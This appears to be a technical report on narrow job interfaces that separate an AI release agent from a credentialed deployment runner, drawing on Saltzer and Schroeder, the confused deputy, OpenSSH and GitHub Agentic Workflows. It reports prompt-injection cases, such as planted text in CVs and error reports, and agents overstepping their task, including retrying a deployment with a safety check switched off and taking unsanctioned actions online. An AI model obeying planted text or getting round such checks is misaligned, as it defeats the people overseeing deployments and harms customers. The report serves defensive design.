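# Allowlisting privileged operations: narrow job interfaces between automated components and deployment

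## An automated component and a process that can deploy

Allowlisting privileged operations limits what an automated program can do to systems where mistakes have serious consequences. The people who run those systems list the few operations the program may request, and a separate process carries out those operations and refuses all others. The idea comes from computer security in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses each step and calls software tools to carry it out.

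The component is the program that decides what to do, whether or not a model drives it. The runner is a separate process that holds the deployment credentials and does the work. The component requests jobs from the runner, each of which is a named operation with fixed behaviour and a declared set of arguments, such as which service and which version. The job interface is the full set of jobs the component may request, with their arguments and limits. It is an allowlist, so the runner refuses any request outside it. A denylist lists only what to refuse and permits everything else.

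### Deployment, credentials and a shell

Deployment puts a new version of a program on the machines that will run it. Engineers turn source code into a build, a packaged copy ready to run. They usually deploy the build to staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, before production, the copy that customers use. A bad deployment to production can close a shop or charge its customers twice, whereas one to staging takes up an afternoon for a few engineers.

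Production machines accept a deployment only from a party that presents a credential, such as a password, a key or a token. Many tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies how these work on the web. Any party that holds a bearer token can use it without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key, so a production system cannot tell from the token alone whether it was presented by the engineer who was meant to have it or by a program that found it in a file.

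A shell, or command language interpreter, is a program that runs text commands. According to the POSIX manual page that Arch Linux publishes, the standard shell reads commands from a line of text, from its input or from a file. Those commands can start almost any program on the machine, and the shell doesn't check whether they will cause serious damage.

An automated component that can run a shell on a machine with deployment credentials can do whatever those credentials allow, because any command it writes can start a program that uses them. Its owners may have intended it only to put new builds on staging, but if the credentials also permit deleting a database, the component can do that too. Narrower credentials help less than one might hope, because a component that can replace a service's code can make that service run anything, with the service's own access to customer data.

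### A release assistant and its runner

Suppose a company runs four services (a storefront, payments, accounts and search), each with a staging copy and a production copy. The company keeps five approved builds of each service so that it can switch to a newer or older one. An AI agent called the release assistant reads test results, change descriptions and error reports and works out which build each copy should run. The release assistant is the automated component, and its requests are handled by a runner, a process that has the credentials to deploy.

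Four services, two environments and five builds give 40 possible deployments, which an engineer could list on a sheet of paper. The actions a shell would allow are too numerous to list. Nobody at the company wants the assistant to take almost any of them, and nobody has ever thought about most of them.

### Three ways to ask for the wrong thing

The assistant may simply make a mistake, such as taking production for staging or misreading which build passed its tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering post on the company's coding agent, describes similar mistakes, in which an agent treats a shared resource as if it were only for testing. In one example, a user asked an agent to cancel a computation on a cluster, and the agent tried to delete the one whose name looked closest, though it might have belonged to someone else.

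In prompt injection, an outsider supplies the wrong idea through text that an agent reads and treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The release assistant reads change descriptions and error reports all day, and outsiders can write parts of both. For example, whatever a customer types into a form may turn up in an error report.

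An agent can also understand its task and pursue it beyond its scope. Anthropic attributes several entries in its internal incident log to this, including attempts to run migrations (changes to the structure of stored data) against a production database. In another example, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with the check switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious case that summer. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had deliberately opened internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The count is therefore evidence that agents go beyond the scope of a task, but it doesn't measure how often they would disobey an explicit order. In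 *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, an opinion piece, Bhushan (2026), who designs authorization systems, says the cause was that the agent's capability was broader than its intended authority, which is also true of a release assistant with a shell.

Anthropic lists one more cause, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, and reported in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The cause matters little for the design of a runner, because a request to deploy the wrong build of payments to production looks the same whether it came from a misreading, a planted instruction or overeagerness. Blocking the request works equally well in each case and doesn't require knowing the assistant's motives, which would be hard to determine.

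### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

The simplest remedy is to instruct the assistant to deploy only approved builds and never touch the payments database. This instruction is worth including because it probably prevents many errors. But the model receives it as text alongside the error reports and change descriptions, and all of that text affects its output.

David C explains why this is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model predicts the next token, roughly a fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and enforces no security boundary between instructions and data. Training models to prioritise instructions and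 marking which passages are data both lower the risk, but he doubts that either will ever remove it. He recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make the same point in systems security terms in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Security engineers try to base their guarantees on a small trusted computing base, the part of a system that has to work correctly for the rest to be safe. In ordinary systems that part is deterministic. For example, a processor that marks a region of memory as non-executable never runs code from it. Training a model "to never do X" gives only a probability that it won't, which varies with the input and the context. If a checker correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, they note, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts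 were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may well do better.

If only 40 operations are wanted, a few lines of ordinary code can refuse all others, whatever text the model produces, so there seems little reason to accept an error rate in deciding which operations exist. Any reviewer, human or model, will make some mistakes, though a good model may make fewer than a person. In March 2026, a second model that Anthropic tested for reviewing an agent's actions before they run missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The company later became more confident. Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that the feature became the default on most plans in August 2026, and quotes a staff member's view that it does far better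 than the average human reviewer on risks such as prompt injection. That is a vendor's judgement of its own product, though it may be right.

### Principles from 1975

The standard source on how to build such limits is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It starts from the observation that a secure system has a negative goal, which is to prevent all unauthorized use. Proving that a system meets this goal would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Because nobody knew how to build large systems without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of these principles apply directly to a runner.

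Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers tend to forget. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and caution about reusing the result of an earlier check. If reviewers withdraw their approval of a payments build at noon, a runner that cached the approval at eleven will continue to deploy the build.

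Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that the task requires. This limits the damage from accidents. It also limits what an attacker can do, because whoever compromises a component inherits its permissions, as the software architecture reference arc42 points out. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) gives another benefit: when something goes wrong, investigators have fewer programs to examine because fewer could have caused it.

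Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, provided that different parties hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham in 1973 and give bank safe-deposit boxes as an example. Suppose a production deployment of the payments service needs both the assistant's request and an engineer's approval. An attacker who plants a sentence that deceives the assistant gains only one of the two keys, as long as the engineer actually reviews the request.

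The remaining principle, fail-safe defaults, is the argument for allowlists, and it is easier to understand after an example of what goes wrong without one. The same paper also describes the protected subsystem, the structure that a job interface copies. A protected subsystem is a collection of programs and data in which only the subsystem's own programs can access the data, and outsiders can call those programs only at designated entry points. Here the runner is the subsystem, the credentials are among its data, and the jobs are its entry points. The paper presents its principles as warnings rather than laws, and says that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

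### The confused deputy

A runner with a few entry points can still go wrong. The classic example involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language, and the staff gave it a licence to write files in its own system directory so it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

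The user had no authority over the billing file. The compiler had that authority for an unrelated purpose and used it on the user's behalf, with no way to distinguish its own authority from the user's. A program is called a confused deputy when another party leads it to use its authority for them in this way. Hardy describes three repairs that do not work. The compiler could refuse output to any other directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse output to its own system directory, but that directory's name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added.

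Tymshare's staff first added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable references that each identify a file and authorize its use. To get debugging output, a user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file can't do this for that file, because they don't have a capability for it.

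The runner is meant to act as a deputy. It can deploy all four services, and it acts on names supplied by an assistant that can't deploy any of them. If the runner checks only whether it is able to carry out a request, the check will nearly always pass, and the assistant will in effect have the runner's credentials. The runner has to check what the assistant is allowed to request. The assistant is also a deputy, and a worse one. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the classical flaw can be fixed but, in his view, the model's can't.

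### Allowlists and denylists

Each failed repair in the compiler story is a small denylist that fails on a case its author did not foresee. Saltzer and Schroeder had already argued for basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, because the designers of any large system will consider some objects inadequately. They call this principle fail-safe defaults and trace it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They add that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to result in refused access, which people notice quickly because their work stops, while a mistake in one that explicitly excludes access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

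For the release assistant the difference comes out like this:

| What nobody planned for | With an allowlist | With a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| The company launches a fifth service | The runner refuses to deploy it until someone adds it | The assistant can deploy it from the first day |
| The deployment software gains an option to skip its checks | The option stays out of reach until a job includes it | The option works until someone thinks to forbid it |
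| Someone leaves out an entry | A legitimate request fails and a person complains | A harmful request can succeed, perhaps unnoticed |
| Someone writes an entry too broadly | A harmful request can succeed, perhaps unnoticed | A legitimate request fails and a person complains |

A denylist is even less reliable with an agent, because the agent, or whoever is feeding it text, can keep producing cases the list doesn't cover. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. An allowlist can refuse an engineer's sensible request at a bad moment because the request isn't listed, so any workable design has to give the engineer another way to pursue it.

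The last row of the table shows how allowlists go wrong in practice. Anthropic found that many users of its coding agent had, for convenience, approved rules broad enough to cover any shell command or any script, so their allowlists permitted nearly everything. The agent's automatic mode now discards such rules when it starts. It identifies them using a denylist of dangerous rules, and the company concedes that any such list will be incomplete. If the release assistant were permitted a "run this command" job, restricting its other jobs would achieve little.

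## Split the work between a component without credentials and a runner with them

The first design step is to separate the process that decides what to deploy from the process that can deploy it. The release assistant writes a request as data, and the runner, which has its own identity, decides whether to act on it. Because the assistant never receives the deployment credentials, an instruction planted in an error report can't make it use them directly or reveal them.

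A request to deploy build b24 of the search service to staging consists of a job name and three values. The runner can check each of these against a list before acting. It takes the job's steps from its own code, so it never executes text that the assistant wrote.

The two processes need separate accounts and preferably separate machines. If both ran under one account, the assistant could open the runner's credentials file. Separate accounts also let the runner tell who sent a request.

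### What each layer may read, write and hold

An authority layer is a part of the system with its own identity and credentials and a single role, which is proposing, approving or executing. For the release assistant, the layers could look like this:

| Layer | May read | May write | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release assistant (proposes) | Test results, change descriptions, error reports, the list of approved builds | Requests | A token that can only read those sources |
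| Approver (approves) | The request, the identity of the requester, the test record of the build | An approval or refusal of that one request | An account that can approve but can't deploy |
| Runner (executes) | Requests, approvals, the list of jobs, the approved builds | The staging and production copies of the four services, and a log | The deployment credentials |

The approver can be a program with fixed rules or, for production, an engineer. For staging, the company might skip the approver and rely on the runner's own checks.

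None of these layers can change the list of jobs, because an assistant that could edit the list could add a job for itself and then request it. Engineers change the list, and other engineers review each change like any other code change.

The assistant's write access needs the most care, because the assistant can influence the runner through anything it can write and the runner reads, even if nobody thought of it as a request. For the same reason, the runner should look up facts itself. The assistant may state that b24 passed its tests, but the runner should get that from the test record.

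### OpenSSH and its monitor

The best-known example of this split is in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines securely. Its server used to run entirely as the superuser, the account that can do anything on a machine, because it had to read the machine's private key and start sessions for any user. The same process also interpreted network data from people who had not yet logged in, so a single programming error in that code could give a stranger control of the machine.

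In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they divided the server. For each connection, an unprivileged process handles the network traffic. It runs under an account with almost no rights, and its file system access is limited to an empty directory. A second process, the monitor, keeps the superuser's privileges. For operations it can't perform itself, the unprivileged process sends the monitor one of a fixed set of requests, such as to sign a message with the machine's private key, look up a user or check a password. The monitor tracks the login's progress and accepts each request only at the right point. After a successful login, a new process takes over the connection with only that user's rights.

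They found that about two thirds of the server's source code could run without special privileges. Logging in and copying files took about as long as before, which isn't surprising, since bulk data never passes through the monitor. They also checked which earlier flaws the split would have contained. One was an integer overflow in code meant to detect attacks on an older version of the protocol, which had let outsiders become superuser without logging in. Another was an off-by-one error in the code that manages channels, which had let people with ordinary accounts become superuser. The split also contained some flaws discovered only after they wrote it, which is better evidence because they couldn't have designed around those.

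An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still send requests to the monitor. They can't copy the machine's private key, but they can ask for a signature when one is due. Errors in the monitor or in the operating system's kernel are as dangerous as before, so it matters that the monitor is small enough to check thoroughly.

The monitor has an easier task than a deployment runner. It can verify a password itself, and a login always follows a known order. A runner cannot use checks like these to decide whether b24 should go to production this afternoon.

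### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub, a company that hosts source code, applies the same split to AI agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows. A user describes a task in a text file, and an agent performs it on an automated machine when an event occurs, such as a customer reporting a bug. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes how the agent's requests become actions. Version 1.29.8, dated 1 October 2026, is a working draft that covers software already in use. It is an unusually detailed public account of a job interface for agents, but it is poorly proofread. It contains contradictions that matter for security, and one section still opens with a drafting note about length limits.

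GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take over the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it runs, and make it do anything its privileges allow. The design therefore tries to keep those privileges small and doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

The agent works with a token that can read the repository but can't change anything on GitHub. Its network traffic passes through a proxy that permits only listed domains. To request an action, the agent calls a tool on the gateway, a small server that runs beside it. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It checks that the request has the right form and appends it to a file as one line.

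When the agent finishes, the system uploads that file as an artifact, a file stored with the run. A separate process with write permissions then downloads the artifact, checks each request and carries out those that pass. GitHub calls this process the safe output processor. In this report's terms, it is a runner, and the operations it offers, such as opening a bug report, posting a comment or starting another workflow, are its jobs.

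The specification forbids passing requests through any channel other than artifact storage, including environment variables, network connections and shared file systems. Its stated reason is that artifact storage provides access control, an audit log and evidence of tampering, which the other channels lack.

An owner can give the processor separate tokens for different operations. The operation that posts comments can have a token that writes only to issues (GitHub's term for bug reports and tasks), and the operation that starts workflows can have another token used only for that. A mistake in the code that posts comments then can't start a deployment.

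GitHub places a second AI agent between the first agent and the processor. It checks the recorded requests and any proposed code changes for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. It has no write permissions, and if it doesn't return a verdict of "safe", the run ends before anything changes. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, with different instructions, so the two may well share some weaknesses. The extra check is useful, but the processor's fixed rules still have to work when the second agent is wrong.

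Delaying all writes until the agent has finished makes some tasks awkward. During the run, the gateway can confirm only that it recorded a request, not whether the request will succeed. If the release assistant worked this way, it could not deploy to staging, watch for errors and then request production in one run. It would need a second run after the staging deployment had finished. This is probably acceptable for releases, and it leaves time for other checks, but it would frustrate a team that wants an agent to respond to an outage minute by minute.

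### Seven validation stages

Before the processor acts on a request, GitHub requires it to go through seven stages in a fixed order:

1. Schema validation compares the request with the declared form of that operation: which fields it must have and what type each one is. A request that doesn't fit gets no further.
2. Limit enforcement counts the requests of each type and compares the count with the configured maximum. If there are too many, the processor refuses every request of that type.
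3. Content sanitization cleans the text fields. For example, it removes invisible characters and unauthorized kinds of link. The processor refuses text that it can't make safe.
4. Domain filtering applies if the owner has listed permitted web domains, and replaces links to any others with a notice.
5. Cross-repository validation applies if the request names another repository, and checks that repository against an allowlist.
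6. Dependency resolution applies if the request refers to something an earlier request was supposed to create. The processor looks up the real item and refuses the request if there isn't one.
7. The processor calls GitHub's programming interface and performs the operation.

If a request fails any of the first six stages, the seventh does not run for it. Other requests in the same batch can still go ahead, unless the failure is an exceeded limit.

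In the first stage, the processor repeats the gateway's checks on the recorded file, because the gateway runs on the agent's side of the boundary and GitHub treats that file as something the agent controls. The processor also drops any field that the operation doesn't declare. When an agent uploads a file, the processor computes the file's size and SHA-256 digest (a short fingerprint of its contents) from the file itself and ignores any values the agent supplied.

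Many operations also need a target, such as the proposed code change to merge. By default, the processor takes the target from the event that started the run and ignores any number the agent supplies. The owner can configure a fixed target instead, or use a wildcard setting to let the agent choose. Without the wildcard, the agent can't direct the processor's authority at an item unrelated to the run, which deals with a large part of the confused deputy problem.

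The third and fourth stages change a request, while the others refuse it. Changing it is sensible for a comment, which is still useful after the processor removes a bad link. A deployment runner should refuse a malformed request instead. If it corrected a malformed build name, for example, it might deploy a build nobody requested.

The processor also does much more than OpenSSH's monitor. It parses, cleans and rewrites long texts from the untrusted side, all in the process that has write permission. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman tried to move that sort of code out of the privileged part. A runner that accepts only a job name and a few short values needs far less of it.

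### Limits on each operation

Each operation has a maximum number of requests per run. If an owner sets a limit of three and the agent makes four requests, GitHub requires the processor to reject all four, because carrying out only some could leave things in an inconsistent state. Somebody will probably notice that none of the requests were carried out. Owners can remove the limit, which should produce a warning when they compile the workflow.

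The default limit on starting other workflows is one. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* illustrates the danger of a higher limit with a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The third round has 27 agents and the fifth has 243. With a limit of one, each round has a single agent. The processor also waits five seconds between starts, and owners can't turn that delay off. Owners can raise the limit. GitHub's *Orchestration* shows a coordinating workflow that may start two named workflows up to ten times in total.

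These limits have two gaps that matter for the release assistant. They count each type of operation separately, so an agent with five types of operation and a limit of one on each can still make five changes. They also apply per run, so if submitting an error report starts a run, an outsider who submits 50 reports gets 50 separate allowances. A separate GitHub setting limits how often one person may trigger a workflow. If it allows five runs an hour and each run can start one workflow, an outsider with one account could start at most five workflows an hour this way. By default, the setting exempts people with write access to the repository.

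### Which repositories an agent may reach

The specification's rule for repositories comes closest to a textbook allowlist. If a request names another repository, the name must exactly match a list entry, including case, and GitHub doesn't allow wildcards or patterns. The processor uses the operation's own list if it has one, and otherwise a general list for the whole workflow. Without either list, the agent can act only on the repository where it runs.

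An operation's own list replaces the general one, so it can add repositories as well as remove them. Suppose the general list contains repositories A and B, and the operation that opens issues has a list containing only C. The agent can then open issues in C but not in A or B. A reviewer who reads only the general list will misjudge what the agent can do.

The same document departs from this rule for the operation that starts workflows, which accepts a wildcard covering every repository in an organization. With the wildcard, any new repository is open to the agent as soon as it exists, which is the weakness of a denylist. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* also describes a setting that lets an agent pick any repository as its target at runtime.

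The sections on security and configuration also give opposite rules for an empty list. According to the security section, the processor refuses requests for other repositories when no list exists. According to the configuration section, the general list is empty by default, which means "no cross-repository restrictions", and the processor goes ahead. An owner who never set a list could get either behaviour. Refusal is stated as a security property and is presumably intended, but anyone who depends on it should test whether the version they run refuses a request for an unlisted repository.

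### One request to start a workflow

Suppose the company builds its release assistant on this system, and keeps a workflow called deploy-search that holds the credentials for deploying the search service. The owner permits the assistant to start that workflow and one other, once per run:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  dispatch-workflow:
    workflows: [deploy-search, rerun-tests]
    max: 1
```

GitHub's user reference guide, *Safe Outputs*, requires a list of workflows for this operation. When the owner compiles the configuration, the compiler checks that each listed workflow exists, can be started on request, and isn't the workflow making the request. The compiler skips these checks for a workflow in another repository, and GitHub doesn't check that the workflow exists until it tries to start it.

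The deploy-search workflow declares its own inputs and their types:

```yaml
on:
  workflow_dispatch:
    inputs:
      environment:
        type: choice
        options: [staging, production]
        required: true
      build:
        type: choice
        options: [b21, b22, b23, b24, b25]
        required: true
```

After reading the test results, the assistant decides that b24 should go to staging, and calls the tool. The gateway records this line:

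```json
{"type": "dispatch_workflow", "workflow_name": "deploy-search", "inputs": {"environment": "staging", "build": "b24"}}
```

Nothing has happened to the search service yet. The assistant finishes, the system uploads the file, and the second AI agent examines it. The processor then checks the request in stages. It confirms that the request has the right form, is the only one of its type, names no other repository, and refers to no earlier request. It also confirms that deploy-search is on the owner's list, a check specific to this operation, and that the inputs match the types deploy-search declares. A request for a build called b99 or a workflow called deploy-payments would fail here.

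The request can also name a ref, which is a branch or other version of the code. On GitHub, the ref determines which version of the workflow definition runs, so allowlisting deploy-search by name gives little protection if the requester can choose a version that somebody has rewritten. If the owner hasn't listed permitted refs, GitHub accepts only the repository's default branch from the agent. But if the agent doesn't name a ref, the processor uses the one the owner configured or, if there isn't one, tries the branch of the proposed change that started the run. An owner who wants only reviewed definitions to run should therefore set the ref explicitly.

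The processor now starts deploy-search, using a token with permission to write to GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows. That permission covers workflows in general, so the owner's list limits the processor to two of them. Deploy-search, not the processor, holds the deployment credentials. It runs under its own identity and puts b24 on the staging machines. The owner can also make the processor wait for a person's approval before it starts anything.

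### Ways to influence the runner without a request

The split works only if the agent can't reach the runner in some other way. The specification describes one such weakness in how the system prepares code changes. A process with a GitHub token searched for the right copy of a repository in a workspace where the agent could also write files, so a compromised agent could arrange those files to make the process work in the wrong directory. After the fix, the process consults a list of directories written by the compiler before searching, searches only within the workspace, and checks the repository against the allowlist before using the result. GitHub concedes that an agent may still redirect a permitted operation to a different directory inside the workspace.

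A similar problem arises when workflows keep notes from one run to the next. If a run started by an unknown outsider can write notes that a trusted run later reads, the outsider can influence the trusted run without sending it a request. GitHub therefore assigns each run one of four trust levels and stores each level's notes separately. A run can read notes from more trusted levels but not from less trusted ones. The release assistant would need the same rule if it kept a memory of past incidents.

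The agent also must not be able to change the configuration. The compiler embeds the limits and lists in the compiled workflow and computes a hash of the settings, so the system can detect changes made between compilation and the run. These measures don't protect against an attacker who gains control of the repository and changes the source itself. For that case, the specification relies on code review, protected branches and signed changes.

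According to GitHub, the isolation between agent and processor also depends on the hardware, the kernel, the container software, and three privileged containers that manage the network, the model traffic and the tool servers. GitHub also notes that correct isolation doesn't help if somebody gives a token the wrong permissions. If the agent found other credentials, it could use them to bypass the arrangement.

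### Valid requests that do harm

Even if every part works as designed, the runner will carry out a harmful request that follows the rules. GitHub admits that an agent in its own system may produce output that looks legitimate and stays within its limits but is still wrong in the circumstances. The specification suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, which mostly find the problem afterwards.

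Suppose a customer submits a form message claiming that the newest build of payments charges people twice. The message reaches the release assistant in an error report, and the assistant requests a rollback to an older build. That build is still on the approved list, but it has a security flaw that the newer one fixed. The request passes the runner's checks because the job exists, the service and build are both permitted, and this is the first request of the run. An engineer who must approve the rollback may well believe the customer's claim too.

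Read-only access can do harm too. An agent that can read private code and post comments can copy the code into a comment, and GitHub lists the exposure of private data in public places as a threat. By default the system restricts what a private workflow can publish, but owners can turn that restriction off. The release assistant is less likely to leak data this way if none of its jobs accepts free text, because a build name has little room for private data such as a customer's address.

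With the split, a deceived assistant can still request any of the 40 deployments, and perhaps three or four of those would cause real trouble at a given moment. The company can reduce that number by offering fewer jobs or narrower arguments, but each reduction removes something the assistant might legitimately need.

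## Choose the kind of interface

The form of an assistant's requests largely determines how much harm it can do if it is deceived. The runner described so far accepts only a job name and a few values. Many companies start with a broader interface, usually because it is already installed.

An open shell accepts any command. A filtered command line also takes commands as text, but compares the text with a set of rules before running it. With one fixed command per key, the server ties each login key to a single program, and runs that program whatever the caller asks for. Named jobs sit behind an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that one program accepts from others. For the release assistant, the four compare like this:

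| Interface | What the assistant can still cause | What the log can show | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open shell | Anything the runner's credentials allow | That a session took place, and perhaps a transcript | Almost nothing to build, but very hard to review |
| Filtered command line | Whatever the permitted programs can do, including things nobody foresaw | The text of each command, but not always what it started | Little to build, then constant work on the rules |
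| One fixed command per key | That command, with any input it accepts | Which key connected, and the input or its hash | A short script and a key for each operation |
| Named jobs behind an API | The listed jobs, with the arguments they accept | The job, its arguments, the requester and the result | A service to install or write, secure and keep running |

### Google's configuration example

In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues work through a similar choice. They use "API" broadly, to mean all the ways anyone can query or change a system's state. By that definition, a Unix machine's API is the POSIX standard, which is enormous. Administrators mostly use it for well-defined tasks, such as installing a package, changing a configuration file or restarting a program, but anyone who logs in to do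 one of these gets access to the whole API. Operating systems can restrict such a user, but Barrett and colleagues regard the need for these restrictions as a fundamental shortcoming of exposing so large an interface.

In their example, an automated program has to deliver a configuration file to a set of web servers. Engineers keep the file in version control and review each change. The automation sends the new file to a few servers first, checks that they are healthy, and then works gradually through the rest. To do this it needs some way to change a file on every server. The chapter compares four:

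| Way to change the file | Size of the interface | Already there? | Complexity | Scaling to many operations | Ease of auditing | Fit with least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell over OpenSSH | Large | Probably | High | Moderate | Poor | Poor |
| Software update system | Varies | Yes | High | Moderate, but other work can reuse it | Good | Varies |
| Fixed command over OpenSSH | Small | Probably not | Low | Hard | Good | Good |
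| Small HTTP receiver | Small | Probably not | Medium | Moderate | Good | Good |

The shell is the common choice because it needs little new code. The automation logs in under the web server's account, writes the file and restarts the server. With the same access it could also stop the server for good, start another program in its place, or read any data the account can read. A bug in the automation could take down all the web servers at once, and anyone who stole its credentials would control them all.

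The shell also leaves a poor record. An auditor learns almost nothing about what someone did from a log entry showing that they opened a session. Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many session-recording tools. Even a full transcript is hard to review, because output from programs that redraw the screen has to be replayed and one connection can carry several interleaved sessions. A small interface can instead record that a particular program pushed a configuration with a particular hash. An auditor can check that hash against the reviewed file in a few seconds.

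A company can also package the configuration as a software update and send it through the system that installs new versions of the web server. Any work on gradual rollout, health checks or signatures then benefits both configuration and software updates. That system doesn't suit every configuration change, though. A list of blocked network addresses may need to reach every server quickly, and building and restarting a container for each change could use too many resources or be too disruptive.

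The fixed command is a short script that receives the file, does a basic check on it and restarts the web server. OpenSSH handles the login, and the caller can only supply a file. This works well for one operation but badly for many. Engineers who invent a text protocol so that one script can handle several operations have started to build their own remote call system. Barrett and colleagues think they would do better to adopt an existing one.

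The HTTP receiver is a small program that runs beside the web server and accepts a new configuration. It is flexible, but engineers have to write it and keep it running on every machine. They can also build the receiver into the web server, which is close to how Google manages its own configuration.

With any of the small interfaces, an attacker who controls the automation can still push a configuration that compromises the web server. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a separate party sign each configuration, so that the automation can deliver a file but can't create one the servers will accept. Each server can also require a token from an independent rate limiter before it accepts a change. A bug in the rollout code is then unlikely to affect the limiter too, and the same limiter can control reboots and new software versions. For the release assistant, the list of approved builds serves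 the same purpose as the signature, so it has to come from somebody other than the assistant.

### One fixed command per key

OpenBSD documents the fixed-command mechanism in its manual for the OpenSSH server. An administrator writes a command beside a public key in a file on the server. When a caller logs in with that key, the server runs the command and ignores any other command the caller sent. A key for deploying the search service to staging might have this line:

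```text
restrict,command="/opt/deploy/search-staging" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... release-assistant
```

The program named there would read one build name from its input, look it up in the list of approved builds and deploy it. Four services and two environments would require eight such keys. Eight is manageable, but letting the assistant also restart services and rerun tests would require 24 keys and 24 scripts.

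`restrict` is easy to leave out, but without it the caller can still ask the server to forward network connections, which might let the assistant reach a database that accepts connections only from that server. An administrator can forbid each type of forwarding separately, but `restrict` turns them all off and will also apply any restriction that OpenSSH adds later.

The administrator can also limit the network addresses from which a key works and give it an expiry date. Both make a stolen key less useful. By default, the server does not use the file of keys if other users can write to it, since anyone who could edit the file could remove the restrictions.

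The server keeps the caller's original command in an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. Some administrators use this to allow several operations with one key. If the script accepts only a few exact words, it is a small job interface. But if it passes the value to a shell, the caller can again run any command, and a reviewer who reads only the file of keys won't notice.

### Google's Tool Proxy

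Another approach is to keep the broad interface and put a checkpoint in front of it. Google describes an example in an earlier chapter of the same book. Its engineers did most of their administrative work with command-line tools, and specifying the wrong machines in a command could stop several services at once. Adding logging and safeguards to every tool would have been difficult and expensive, so Google built the Tool Proxy, a program that receives a command line and runs it for the engineer.

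The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front. The proxy records the request and checks a policy to see whether the engineer belongs to a permitted group. For a sensitive command, it waits until a second person approves. It then runs the tool and sends back the output when the tool finishes. The production servers refuse administrative actions from anywhere but the proxy, except in emergencies.

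Google's sample policy covers a single tool, the command-line client for Borg, which runs programs across Google's clusters of machines. Members of an administrators' group may run the client with any parameters once a lead administrator has approved the command. Google's example is a command that stops a job in production. The policy adds a record and a second person's approval, but it still permits every operation the tool supports, including very damaging ones.

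A second person's approval may not add much if they can't tell what a command will do. Barrett and colleagues observe that people who approve a call to a small API can be much more confident about what they are authorizing. A reviewer can check "deploy b24 of search to staging" at a glance, whereas a long command line needs an expert, who may have a queue of them to review. The Tool Proxy is a sensible compromise for engineers, whose work varies too much to turn into jobs all at once. It suits the release assistant less well, because an agent can produce requests far faster than anyone can read them.

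Google's proxy forwards the identity of the person who made the request and acts on that person's behalf, so it has no high privileges of its own to misuse. The release assistant has no such authority to forward, so its runner remains a potential confused deputy and needs a narrow interface more than the proxy does.

The proxy can become a single point of failure, so Google runs several copies. Mistakes in its policies can also cause problems, so Google gives its engineers templates with secure defaults. But the proxy can add controls to a closed-source system that its owner cannot modify.

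The Tool Proxy is part of Zero Touch Prod, a project that requires every change to production to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through audited emergency access. Google estimated in 2020 that the project could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it had evaluated. The estimate covers the whole project, so it doesn't separate the benefit of narrower interfaces from that of logging or approvals.

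### Why filtering command text is weak

A stricter policy for such a proxy could compare the whole command with a list of permitted patterns. It would allowlist the text of commands rather than the operations they perform, and the same text can have very different effects.

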